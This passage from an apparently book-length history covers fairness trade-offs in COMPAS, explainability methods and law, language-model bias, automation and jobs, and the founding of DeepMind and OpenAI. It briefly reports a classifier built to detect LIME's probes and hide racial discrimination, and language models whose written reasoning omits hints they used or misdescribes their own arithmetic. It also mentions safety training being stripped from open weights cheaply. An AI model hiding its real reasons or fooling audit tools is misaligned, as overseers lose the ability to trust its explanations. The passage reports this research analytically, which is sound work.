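The equation follows from counting people. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000, 60 percent of the people a program flags go on to reoffend (a PPV of 0.6) and the program misses 35 percent of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.35). If half of the first group reoffends, the program correctly flags 325 of the 500 reoffenders. For those 325 to be 60 percent of its flags, it must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43 percent. If 40 percent of the second group reoffends, it correctly flags 260 people and wrongly flags about 173 of the other 600, or 29 percent. The program's flags are equally accurate in both groups and it catches the same share of reoffenders, but people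 who will not reoffend are much more likely to be flagged in the first group.

Equalising the error rates creates a different inequality. If the program wrongly flags 35 percent of non-reoffenders and misses 35 percent of reoffenders in both groups, 65 percent of the people it flags in the first group will reoffend, compared with 55 percent in the second. The same warning then indicates a different risk in each group, which Northpointe wanted to avoid.

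Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three conditions for scores that express a probability. Scores should be calibrated, so that in each group about 70 percent of people with a score of 0.7 reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not reoffend.

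A few lines of algebra show the conflict. Let y be the average score of reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, a group's overall average equals its reoffending rate, so p · y + (1 − p) · x = p, which rearranges to

(1 − p) · x = p · (1 − y)

If p differs between two groups, x and y can be the same in both only when x is 0 and y is 1, which means the program predicts perfectly. The only other way to meet all three conditions is for both groups to reoffend at the same rate. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that coming close to all three conditions requires coming close to one of these special cases. The result holds for any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition, so replacing COMPAS with a deep network or a person would not avoid it.

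The theorem does not settle which kind of fairness to prefer. People who will not reoffend have good reason to care about the false positive rate, because it determines their chance of being punished needlessly. Chouldechova calculated the effect in a simple case where a high-risk label always brings a longer penalty. If the label adds 12 months, the COMPAS false positive rates imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve on average 12 × (0.45 − 0.23), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants who would not have reoffended. The gap in false positives also appeared among people charged with minor offences who had few previous arrests or convictions. She nevertheless opposed abandoning such tools in response to bad headlines, since statistical predictions tend to be more accurate than professional judgement and people may be biased too.

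None of this clears COMPAS, because the equation takes the reoffending rates as given, and those rates come from records of arrests and charges, not crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, a score that predicts arrests accurately will exaggerate how dangerous they are, and we cannot tell from the Broward County data by how much. ProPublica also accidentally kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which raised the overall reoffending rate by about a quarter, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false negative rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the false negative rate only among people who did.

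### Decisions no one could explain

Defendants could not check how their risk scores were calculated. Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge should not have used a COMPAS score at his sentencing, because he could not examine how the program worked. In July 2016 the court allowed the score, provided that judges received written warnings about its limits and did not let it decide the sentence. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept its formula secret for commercial reasons, but the formula may have had little advantage over much simpler ones. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS using only a person's age and number of previous convictions.

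Deep networks are hard to explain, even for the companies that own them. Russ Altman, who works on medicine and computing at Stanford, raised this problem in his contribution to the May 2015 *Nature* comment in which Russell warned about weapons. He expected doctors to reject a complicated recommendation unless someone could explain how and why the system had reached it, but he observed that better systems are often harder to explain. He also worried that only people who could pay would benefit from AI in medicine.

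That summer Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research and his colleagues published a case from a project he had worked on in the 1990s. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but another program, trained on the same records to produce readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk. The records were accurate, but patients with asthma had done better than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because of the prediction would have denied them the treatment that kept them alive.

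The researchers could delete a bad rule, but they assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, perhaps with others that nobody had noticed. They judged it too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler, less accurate method. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues showed that this sacrifice might be unnecessary. Their model adds up separate contributions:

log(q/(1 − q)) = b + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

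where q is the chance of death and b is a constant. It can also include terms for pairs of factors. Doctors can look at each contribution as a graph. If asthma contributes −0.3, for example, it multiplies the odds of death by about 0.74, and a doctor who knows why can remove the term. On these records the model was as accurate as methods that nobody could read.

Such a model works better on a table of symptoms than on a photograph, because the brightness of a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. For images and text, researchers more often tried to explain a black-box model from its inputs and outputs.

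### The husky and the wolf

The best known of these methods, LIME, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain why a network recognised a wolf, LIME divides the picture into patches and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It then asks the network about every copy and fits a simple formula to the answers by minimising

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

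Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the network's answer, g(z) is the answer from the simple formula, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula assigns a number to each patch, and LIME displays the few patches that matter most. LIME uses only the network's answers, so it works on almost any classifier.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed why LIME was useful by applying it to a program that sorted online messages about Christianity and atheism. The program was right 94 percent of the time on test messages from the same collection as its training data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. On web pages, its accuracy fell to 57.3 percent. A version trained without many of these words scored lower on the original test but reached 69 percent on the web pages, so anyone choosing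 by test score would have picked the program that did worse on the web pages.

In the best-known experiment from "Why Should I Trust You?" (2016), researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training pictures stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After the students saw explanations showing which parts of the images the classifier had used, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow or the background.

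The experiment was small and had no comparison group, so some students might have noticed the snow just from seeing the same pictures twice. Snow is also an easy flaw to recognise once pointed out. LIME describes a network's behaviour only near one example, and it fails when no patch of the image accounts for the result, as when a network labels a photograph old-fashioned because of its brown tint.

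LIME can also be deceived. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built a program that judged the defendants in ProPublica's data entirely by race. But it detected the artificial copies that LIME generates and judged those on harmless grounds, so LIME's explanations hid the discrimination. A company's explanation of its own system is therefore weak evidence unless someone else can test the system directly.

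### A right to explanation?

In June 2016, two months after the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman of Oxford wrote that the law would give people a right to explanation. Anyone affected by an algorithm's decision could ask how it was made, which companies that used deep networks would struggle to answer.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi answered that the regulation gave people no right to have a particular decision explained. It restricts important decisions that a machine makes without human involvement, and lets people demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Only a non-binding recital in the preamble mentions an explanation of the decision itself. The binding text does require companies to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and her colleagues took this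 to mean a general description of the system, such as which kinds of data a bank considers, rather than the reasons it refused one customer.

Other lawyers thought their careful reading was too narrow, because general information may not help someone challenge a particular decision. Companies could also try to avoid the restriction by arguing that a credit score was not a decision and that the lender made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice largely ruled out that argument in December 2023, when it held that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily.

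The main question came before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) after a phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month, following an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. On 27 February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. It cannot just give her a complicated formula, which most people would not understand, but it could tell her how different personal data would have changed the result.

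The law firm CMS sums up the ruling as "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it" in *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025). A company cannot use trade secrets as an automatic excuse. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company can be required to show the information to a court or authority, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

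Goodman and Flaxman were therefore right about the outcome, although the court based it on the customer's right of access to information, not on the recital. But the explanation the court described is less demanding than an account of a network's inner workings. Working with the computer scientist Chris Russell, Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed similar explanations in 2017, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been 5,000 euros higher". A company can find such an explanation by trying different inputs. It tells the applicant what to change but may leave out other reasons, including unfair ones.

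### Bias in language models

Large language models learn from far more text than the Google News embedding did, and their developers train them to avoid offensive answers. That training has worked better on what the models state openly than on the associations they draw. In a 2025 study, Xuechunzi Bai, Angelina Wang and colleagues tested eight models that appeared unbiased when asked directly. They had the models pair words with groups of people, a test adapted from psychology, and found stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health in all eight.

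Dialect can trigger similar associations. In *Nature* in 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked them to judge the speakers. In hypothetical murder trials with the text as the only evidence, the models chose a death sentence for 27.7 percent of the African American English speakers and 22.8 percent of the standard American English speakers. Training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive without removing this difference. Nobody sentences defendants this way, so the experiment measures an association and not actual harm.

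Results are less uniform in hiring, which is a more realistic use. In 2025 Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 randomised CVs. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower ones. The same year, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that models showed little bias in simple hiring tests. When the tests included realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, the share of candidates the models would interview differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An employer therefore cannot assume that a model is fair because it passed someone else's test, or predict which group it will favour.

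### How much can researchers explain?

A language model can be asked to explain its answer. The reasons it writes can be useful evidence, but they may leave out what actually decided the answer. Karvonen and Marks found no sign of the bias in the reasoning that models wrote before judging a candidate. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested written reasoning more generally in 2025 by adding hints about the answer to questions. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only 25 percent of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39 percent.

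Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, traces the calculation inside the network. In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its internal activity with a large set of "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and mapped how these influenced one another. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it produced "Sacramento". This experiment is much stronger evidence than a highlighted patch in a photograph, because the researchers predicted the effect of changing an internal step and then observed it.

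In the same study, the model gave a false account of how it had added two numbers. To add 36 and 59, it combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the calculation. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also got disappointing results that month from a related technique for finding features. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal values was better at detecting users with harmful intentions, and the team gave the technique a lower priority.

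Bias in a model can be reduced without fully understanding how the model works. Karvonen and Marks searched several openly available models for internal directions corresponding to race and gender, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done with word vectors, and neutralised them while the models assessed candidates. Racial and gender gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. The method does not explain why a model rejected a particular applicant, and employers cannot use it on rented models such as GPT-4o or Claude, because the companies that own them do not give customers access to their internal computations.

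## Would deep learning take people's jobs?

Unfair software could keep an applicant from getting a job, but economists, journalists and politicians in the same years argued about a broader danger, that machines would learn to do the work. Much of the argument started from an estimate in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) that 47 percent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of "computerisation", meaning that computer-controlled equipment takes over the job. Carl Benedikt Frey studied the economics of technology at Oxford, and Michael Osborne later presented their work at the Puerto Rico conference.

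Economists had usually assumed that computers replace people in routine tasks, whose steps a programmer can write down. In 2004 two of them, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated for rules. Six years later Google announced that it had converted several Toyotas to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that, with enough data, computers could learn almost any task except handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that depends on understanding and persuading people.

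### From 70 occupations to 702

Frey and Osborne first read job descriptions from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, with a group of machine learning researchers. For each occupation they asked whether the best existing equipment could do the tasks, given plenty of data. They labelled the occupation 1 if they thought the equipment could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. They labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about.

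To cover the rest, they took nine O*NET ratings that matched the three difficult kinds of work, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. A program called a Gaussian process classifier learned from the 70 examples how the ratings went with the labels. It then gave each of 702 occupations a score f and converted it to a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

An occupation scores high if its ratings resemble those of the occupations the experts considered automatable. A score of 0 means 50 percent, 0.85 means 70 percent and 2 means 88 percent.

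The researchers checked the program by training it on half of the labelled occupations and testing it on the other half, and they repeated this a hundred times. The program ranked an occupation that the experts had labelled 1 above one they had labelled 0 about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the experts had judged consistently, but the test couldn't check whether they had judged correctly, because nobody had yet automated the occupations in question.

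Frey and Osborne called a probability of automation above 70 percent high risk and one below 30 percent low risk. About 65 million jobs, or 47 percent of the roughly 138 million in their data, were high risk. These included most jobs in transport, office support and factories, as well as those of cashiers and telemarketers. Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two".

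Frey and Osborne's figure of 47 percent referred to jobs that machines might be able to do, not jobs that would disappear. They didn't consider whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker or what new jobs might appear. But they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, and wrote that most transport and logistics workers were likely to be replaced, so it was partly understandable that readers took the number for a forecast of job losses.

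### The OECD's 9 percent

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a reply by Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole jobs, and that people with the same job title often do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent chance of automation, but only 24 percent of those clerks could do their work without either group work or face-to-face contact. For shop assistants the figures were 92 percent and 4 percent.

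Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which adults in 21 countries described what they did at work. They fitted a formula linking American workers' tasks, education, income and other details to Frey and Osborne's occupation scores, then used it to score each person's own job. With the same 70 percent cutoff, 9 percent of jobs were at high risk, both in the United States and on average across the 21 countries. The range was from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. Other researchers had applied the occupation scores directly to Germany and found 59 percent of jobs at high risk.

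To see where such a gap comes from, suppose that 1,000 people work as shipping clerks. Their official job description lists only entering orders, printing labels and checking invoices, all of which software can do. Most clerks also phone customers about lost parcels and train new staff, which software cannot do.

| Number of clerks | Share of their time that software could take over | High risk if we judge the occupation | High risk if we judge each job |
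|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 percent | 100 | 100 |
| 600 | 60 percent | 600 | 0 |
| 300 | 40 percent | 300 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 58 percent | 1,000 | 100 |

An expert who judges the occupation by its description would label all of it automatable, so all 1,000 jobs count as at risk. If we instead look at each clerk's week and count only the jobs in which software could do at least 70 percent of the hours, the total is 100. Software could do 58 percent of all the clerks' hours, so an employer who reorganised the work could ship the same number of parcels with 420 clerks. If cheaper shipping then doubled the number of parcels, the employer would need 840. We can't tell from either count of jobs at risk how many clerks will be out of work.

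Arntz and colleagues made much the same point about their own figure. They expected firms to adopt new machines slowly, workers to switch tasks, and new technology to create some jobs. They thought most of the harm would fall on workers with few qualifications.

The 9 percent estimate is no more reliable than the 47 percent one. Arntz and colleagues built on Frey and Osborne's scores, so they did not independently judge what machines could do. A fitted formula also tends to give less extreme values than the data behind it, which by itself moves jobs below a 70 percent cutoff, and a job at 69 percent isn't counted at all. In 2018 Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, also writing for the OECD, estimated that 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk and expected another 32 percent to change substantially.

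### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known forecast about a single profession. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

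Ten years later, hospitals are short of radiologists. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since Hinton's remark. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only that AI would read the images, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

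He was partly right about the images. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers and reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent. But one Canadian study found that radiologists spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do, and supervise them. Demand for scans has kept growing too, as the demand for shipping clerks' work does when their employer gets more parcels. Frey and Osborne, who looked at whole occupations, had put most health-care jobs in the low-risk group.

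### The White House paper and basic income

In December 2016 President Obama's advisers published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, a follow-up to the White House's October report on AI. They cited both the 47 percent and the 9 percent estimates of jobs at risk without choosing between them. They paid more attention to who would be affected. Using Frey and Osborne's risk scores, they calculated that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. They also estimated that self-driving vehicles threatened between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs.

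The advisers recommended investing in AI, improving education and training, and helping workers who lost their jobs, partly through stronger unemployment insurance and a higher minimum wage. Obama left office a month later, which left his administration little time to act on the recommendations. In March 2017 the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said job losses from AI were 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen".

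Others wanted a basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work. Russell and colleagues had listed it as a research topic in January 2015 and noted that unemployment differs from leisure because it often brings unhappiness and isolation. A year later Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had just co-founded OpenAI, announced that he would fund a study of basic income. Swiss voters rejected a basic income in June 2016 by about 77 to 23 percent. In January 2017 Finland began paying 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month for two years.

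The obvious difficulty with a universal basic income was its cost. Paying $1,000 a month to about 250 million American adults would take $3 trillion a year, when total federal spending was about $3.9 trillion. Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, argued that replacing existing benefits with equal payments to everyone would take money from the poor, and that doing so meant giving up too early on keeping people in work.

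The study Altman started gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than people who received $50 a month. Such trials help to predict what people do with extra money when jobs are available, but not how a society would manage if there were few jobs, which was the question that had prompted them.

### Young workers in 2026

The best evidence that AI is now affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could help with or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two fifths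 of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent. Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and did not appear where people mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that language models are good at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn on the job.

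Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Other economists have proposed different causes. Google economists, for example, blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for each one and then comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed.

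| Adjusted for | Shortfall in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education explains about half, and the 8 points that remain after all three adjustments could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be the route by which AI has its effect, since graduates do the kind of work that language models are good at. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect they want to measure. We cannot tell from the payroll data which interpretation is right. The gap is also larger in these data than in national surveys.

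The economist David Deming suspects that remote work has reduced junior hiring. Remote work makes new staff more expensive to train, according to research by Emanuel and colleagues cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), Deming also notes that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. That timing makes it hard to blame AI alone, though it doesn't explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026. A weak labour market probably matters too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, and few of them do work that language models can do.

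Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of a sudden change in unemployment among the newest graduates. They used a national household survey covering June, July and August 2026. The rate among recent graduates was 7.3 percent, according to the Greek news site Reporter.gr, and TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect on hiring* reports that summer rates since 2022 had ranged from 6.3 to 7.8 percent. The rate had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points but did not change the result. Fairlie and Wu did find some link between unemployment in 2026 and occupations that can be done remotely.

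The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A computer science graduate who works in a café because she can't find a programming job isn't on a software company's payroll, but the household survey counts her as employed. In the second quarter of 2026, 42 percent of recent graduates had jobs that don't usually require a degree, according to New York Fed figures in *The Capability Transfer* (2026). That share was also around 40 percent before the pandemic, so it doesn't prove that AI had an effect. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for certain kinds of office work, and AI is plausibly part of the reason.

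Frey and Osborne expected other workers to be hit first. They found the risk fell as wages and education rose, and placed most computing, engineering and arts jobs in the low-risk group. They also thought even a conversation in plain text was hard for a computer. Language models have since learned to write, draw and program, while almost all trucks still have drivers.

### A subject for economists

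In January 2015, Russell and colleagues put the economy first among their short-term priorities, ahead of law and the computer science needed to make systems reliable. The researchers working on jobs and on AI safety knew each other well. Frey and Osborne thanked Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey for their suggestions, and the Future of Humanity Institute described their jobs forecast as part of a programme it ran with another Oxford institution. Even so, AI safety researchers did little further work on employment.

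The most likely reason is that job loss isn't an accident as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defined the word. If a robot cleans perfectly and takes a cleaner's job, engineers have no fault to fix. Better reward functions and off switches would not help her, and might speed up her replacement, because a reliable robot is easier to sell. Retraining, benefits or a different tax system could help her, but those are matters for governments.

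Economists already knew how to study jobs and wages using payroll records and household surveys, and universities and central banks employed them to do it. A machine learning researcher who wanted to study wages would have had to train in another field. By contrast, hardly anyone specialized in AI safety problems such as off switches and reward hacking.

Economists need some idea of what a technology will be able to do to forecast its effects. Frey and Osborne got theirs from the machine learning researchers who helped them label 70 occupations. The researchers' low expectations of what machines could do in writing and creative work turned out to be among the weakest parts of the forecast.

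## Who could be trusted to build powerful AI?

Economists worried that a few companies would collect most of the gains from automation. People who expected AGI feared that whoever built it first could overrule everyone else. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI took this seriously enough to seek legal limits on who would control their work.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported 400 million pounds. DeepMind's founders wanted to build general AI, and one of them, Shane Legg, had told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. According to press reports at the time, the founders agreed to sell on condition that Google kept their technology out of weapons and set up an ethics board to oversee it.

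Google never published the names of the board's members. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine owned by The Economist, that Google and DeepMind had signed an agreement before the sale that gave the board, not Google's management, control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a 2015 meeting of the board, held at SpaceX. Musk came away convinced that Google did not intend to accept limits on its authority. By the end of that year he was backing a direct competitor, which made him an awkward choice to supervise DeepMind. Later accounts suggest that the board never became a working body.

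DeepMind's founders spent several years negotiating with Google for more independence, including a legal structure like a non-profit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in 2023.

Nobody outside the companies has seen the agreement, and most of these accounts rely on anonymous sources, so it is unclear what power the board would have had. But DeepMind's bargaining position was strongest before the sale, when it could still refuse. Afterwards, Google owned the company and paid for its researchers and computers, so the founders had little left to offer in return for a board that might overrule Google.

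### "Someone other than Google"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, emailed Musk to say he thought it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to hold the technology for the world and start-up-style pay for the researchers. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the exchange from court exhibits.

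Altman's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone. Even if nobody can stop AI, a new laboratory makes the world safer only if it is more careful than Google and competing with it does not make Google less careful. Altman doesn't discuss either condition in his email.

Altman sent a fuller plan on 24 June. The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. The plan was meant to keep AI out of the hands of a few people, but five rich men would decide what was good for the world when that was not obvious. Altman proposed Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Musk agreed to all of it.

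The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would aim to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and said that backers had committed $1 billion. The figure came from Musk, who had warned on 22 November that $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and had promised to cover whatever the other backers did not give. He contributed $38 million in the first years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*.

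Musk has since given a more personal explanation of how OpenAI began. On 28 April 2026, testifying in the lawsuit he filed against the company in 2024, he described an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page. By Musk's account, Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. When Musk objected that Page was not taking the risks seriously, Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of that insult, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

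This account comes from a plaintiff who wanted the jury to see OpenAI as a charity founded for safety. Some such quarrel probably took place. The New York Times places it in front of guests at Musk's birthday party in 2015, although Isaacson dates it to 2013. The emails support the general motive better than the story of the quarrel. The proposal of May 2015 came from Altman rather than Musk, and it mentions Google but neither Page nor an insult. Musk's own emails are mostly about DeepMind. On 22 February 2016 he wrote that it was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he told an aide that the founders had created OpenAI to keep AI from being controlled by any one company or person, and gave Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of how quickly the technology could go wrong. These messages are better evidence of his thinking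 than testimony ten years later, but OpenAI and the two sides' lawyers chose which ones to release, and parts are blacked out.

### Should the research be open?

In interviews at OpenAI's launch, Musk and Altman said the best protection against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Altman reasoned that because most people are good, their many AI systems would restrain the few that belonged to bad actors.

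Six days later the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published a criticism, "Should AI Be Open?", on his blog Slate Star Codex. He pointed out that careless developers can copy an open design as easily as careful ones. A cautious team that is ahead has time to work out how to control its system. If it publishes everything, a team that skips this work can take the design and finish first. Altman's reply that good people outnumber bad ones works only if many systems of similar strength exist at the same time. It fails if the first AGI improves itself so fast that nothing else can restrain it, or if attacking is much easier than defending.

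On 2 January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the released emails sent Musk the essay and warned that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, replied within an hour that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered the email with "Yup".

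OpenAI published this email in 2024 to show that Musk had known its plans. The email also shows that the founders privately saw openness partly as a way to recruit, which the public had not heard. They did not hide their reservations completely, though. The announcement said only that researchers would be "strongly encouraged" to publish, and in March 2016 co-founder Greg Brockman proposed telling *Wired* that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately.

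Nick Bostrom gave the question its most careful treatment in "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", published in *Global Policy* in 2017. He considered different kinds of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques and goals seemed good on almost any view. Publishing code and scientific results would be mostly beneficial in the short term, because useful methods would spread faster, but it could later bring competitors so close together that none could risk the delay caused by taking precautions. The answer also depends on whose interests count. People alive today might gain from reaching advanced AI sooner, since they would live to enjoy it, while future generations have more reason to want it to arrive safely.

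An earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, "Racing to the Precipice", shows how a narrow lead could cause harm. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a safe win by a rival is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0, where e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

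Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) · s. The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means the leader can afford at most

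s = Δ / e

or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. If it shares its research and its lead falls to 0.1, it can afford only 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to three quarters. But if the two teams trusted each other more and e fell to 0.1, the leader could take every precaution even with that small lead.

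In this model, openness is dangerous when it narrows the gap between teams without making them friendlier. The early emails are a bad sign, because they show that Musk hated the thought of DeepMind winning. But safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences together. The model leaves out much of the case for openness, such as the chance that outsiders will find faults. It also ignores what a winner might do with a safe but obedient AGI, which was the founders' main fear.

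OpenAI did become less open. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might use it to produce misleading text. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. When it launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or how it had trained it, citing both safety and competition. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted, since either one would lead a company to keep the details secret.

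Meta, DeepSeek and other companies have released the weights of powerful models, which lets anyone run and alter them. There is evidence both for and against doing this. Researchers needed such access to remove racial and gender bias from models' hiring decisions. In 2023 another group spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from one of Meta's largest models. A company cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, so withholding a model for a few months leaves it with more options than releasing the model would.

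### Control of OpenAI

Producing research cost much more than sharing it. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that progress depended on fast computers, and estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips. The founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company that could raise capital, and the discussion soon turned to who would be in charge.

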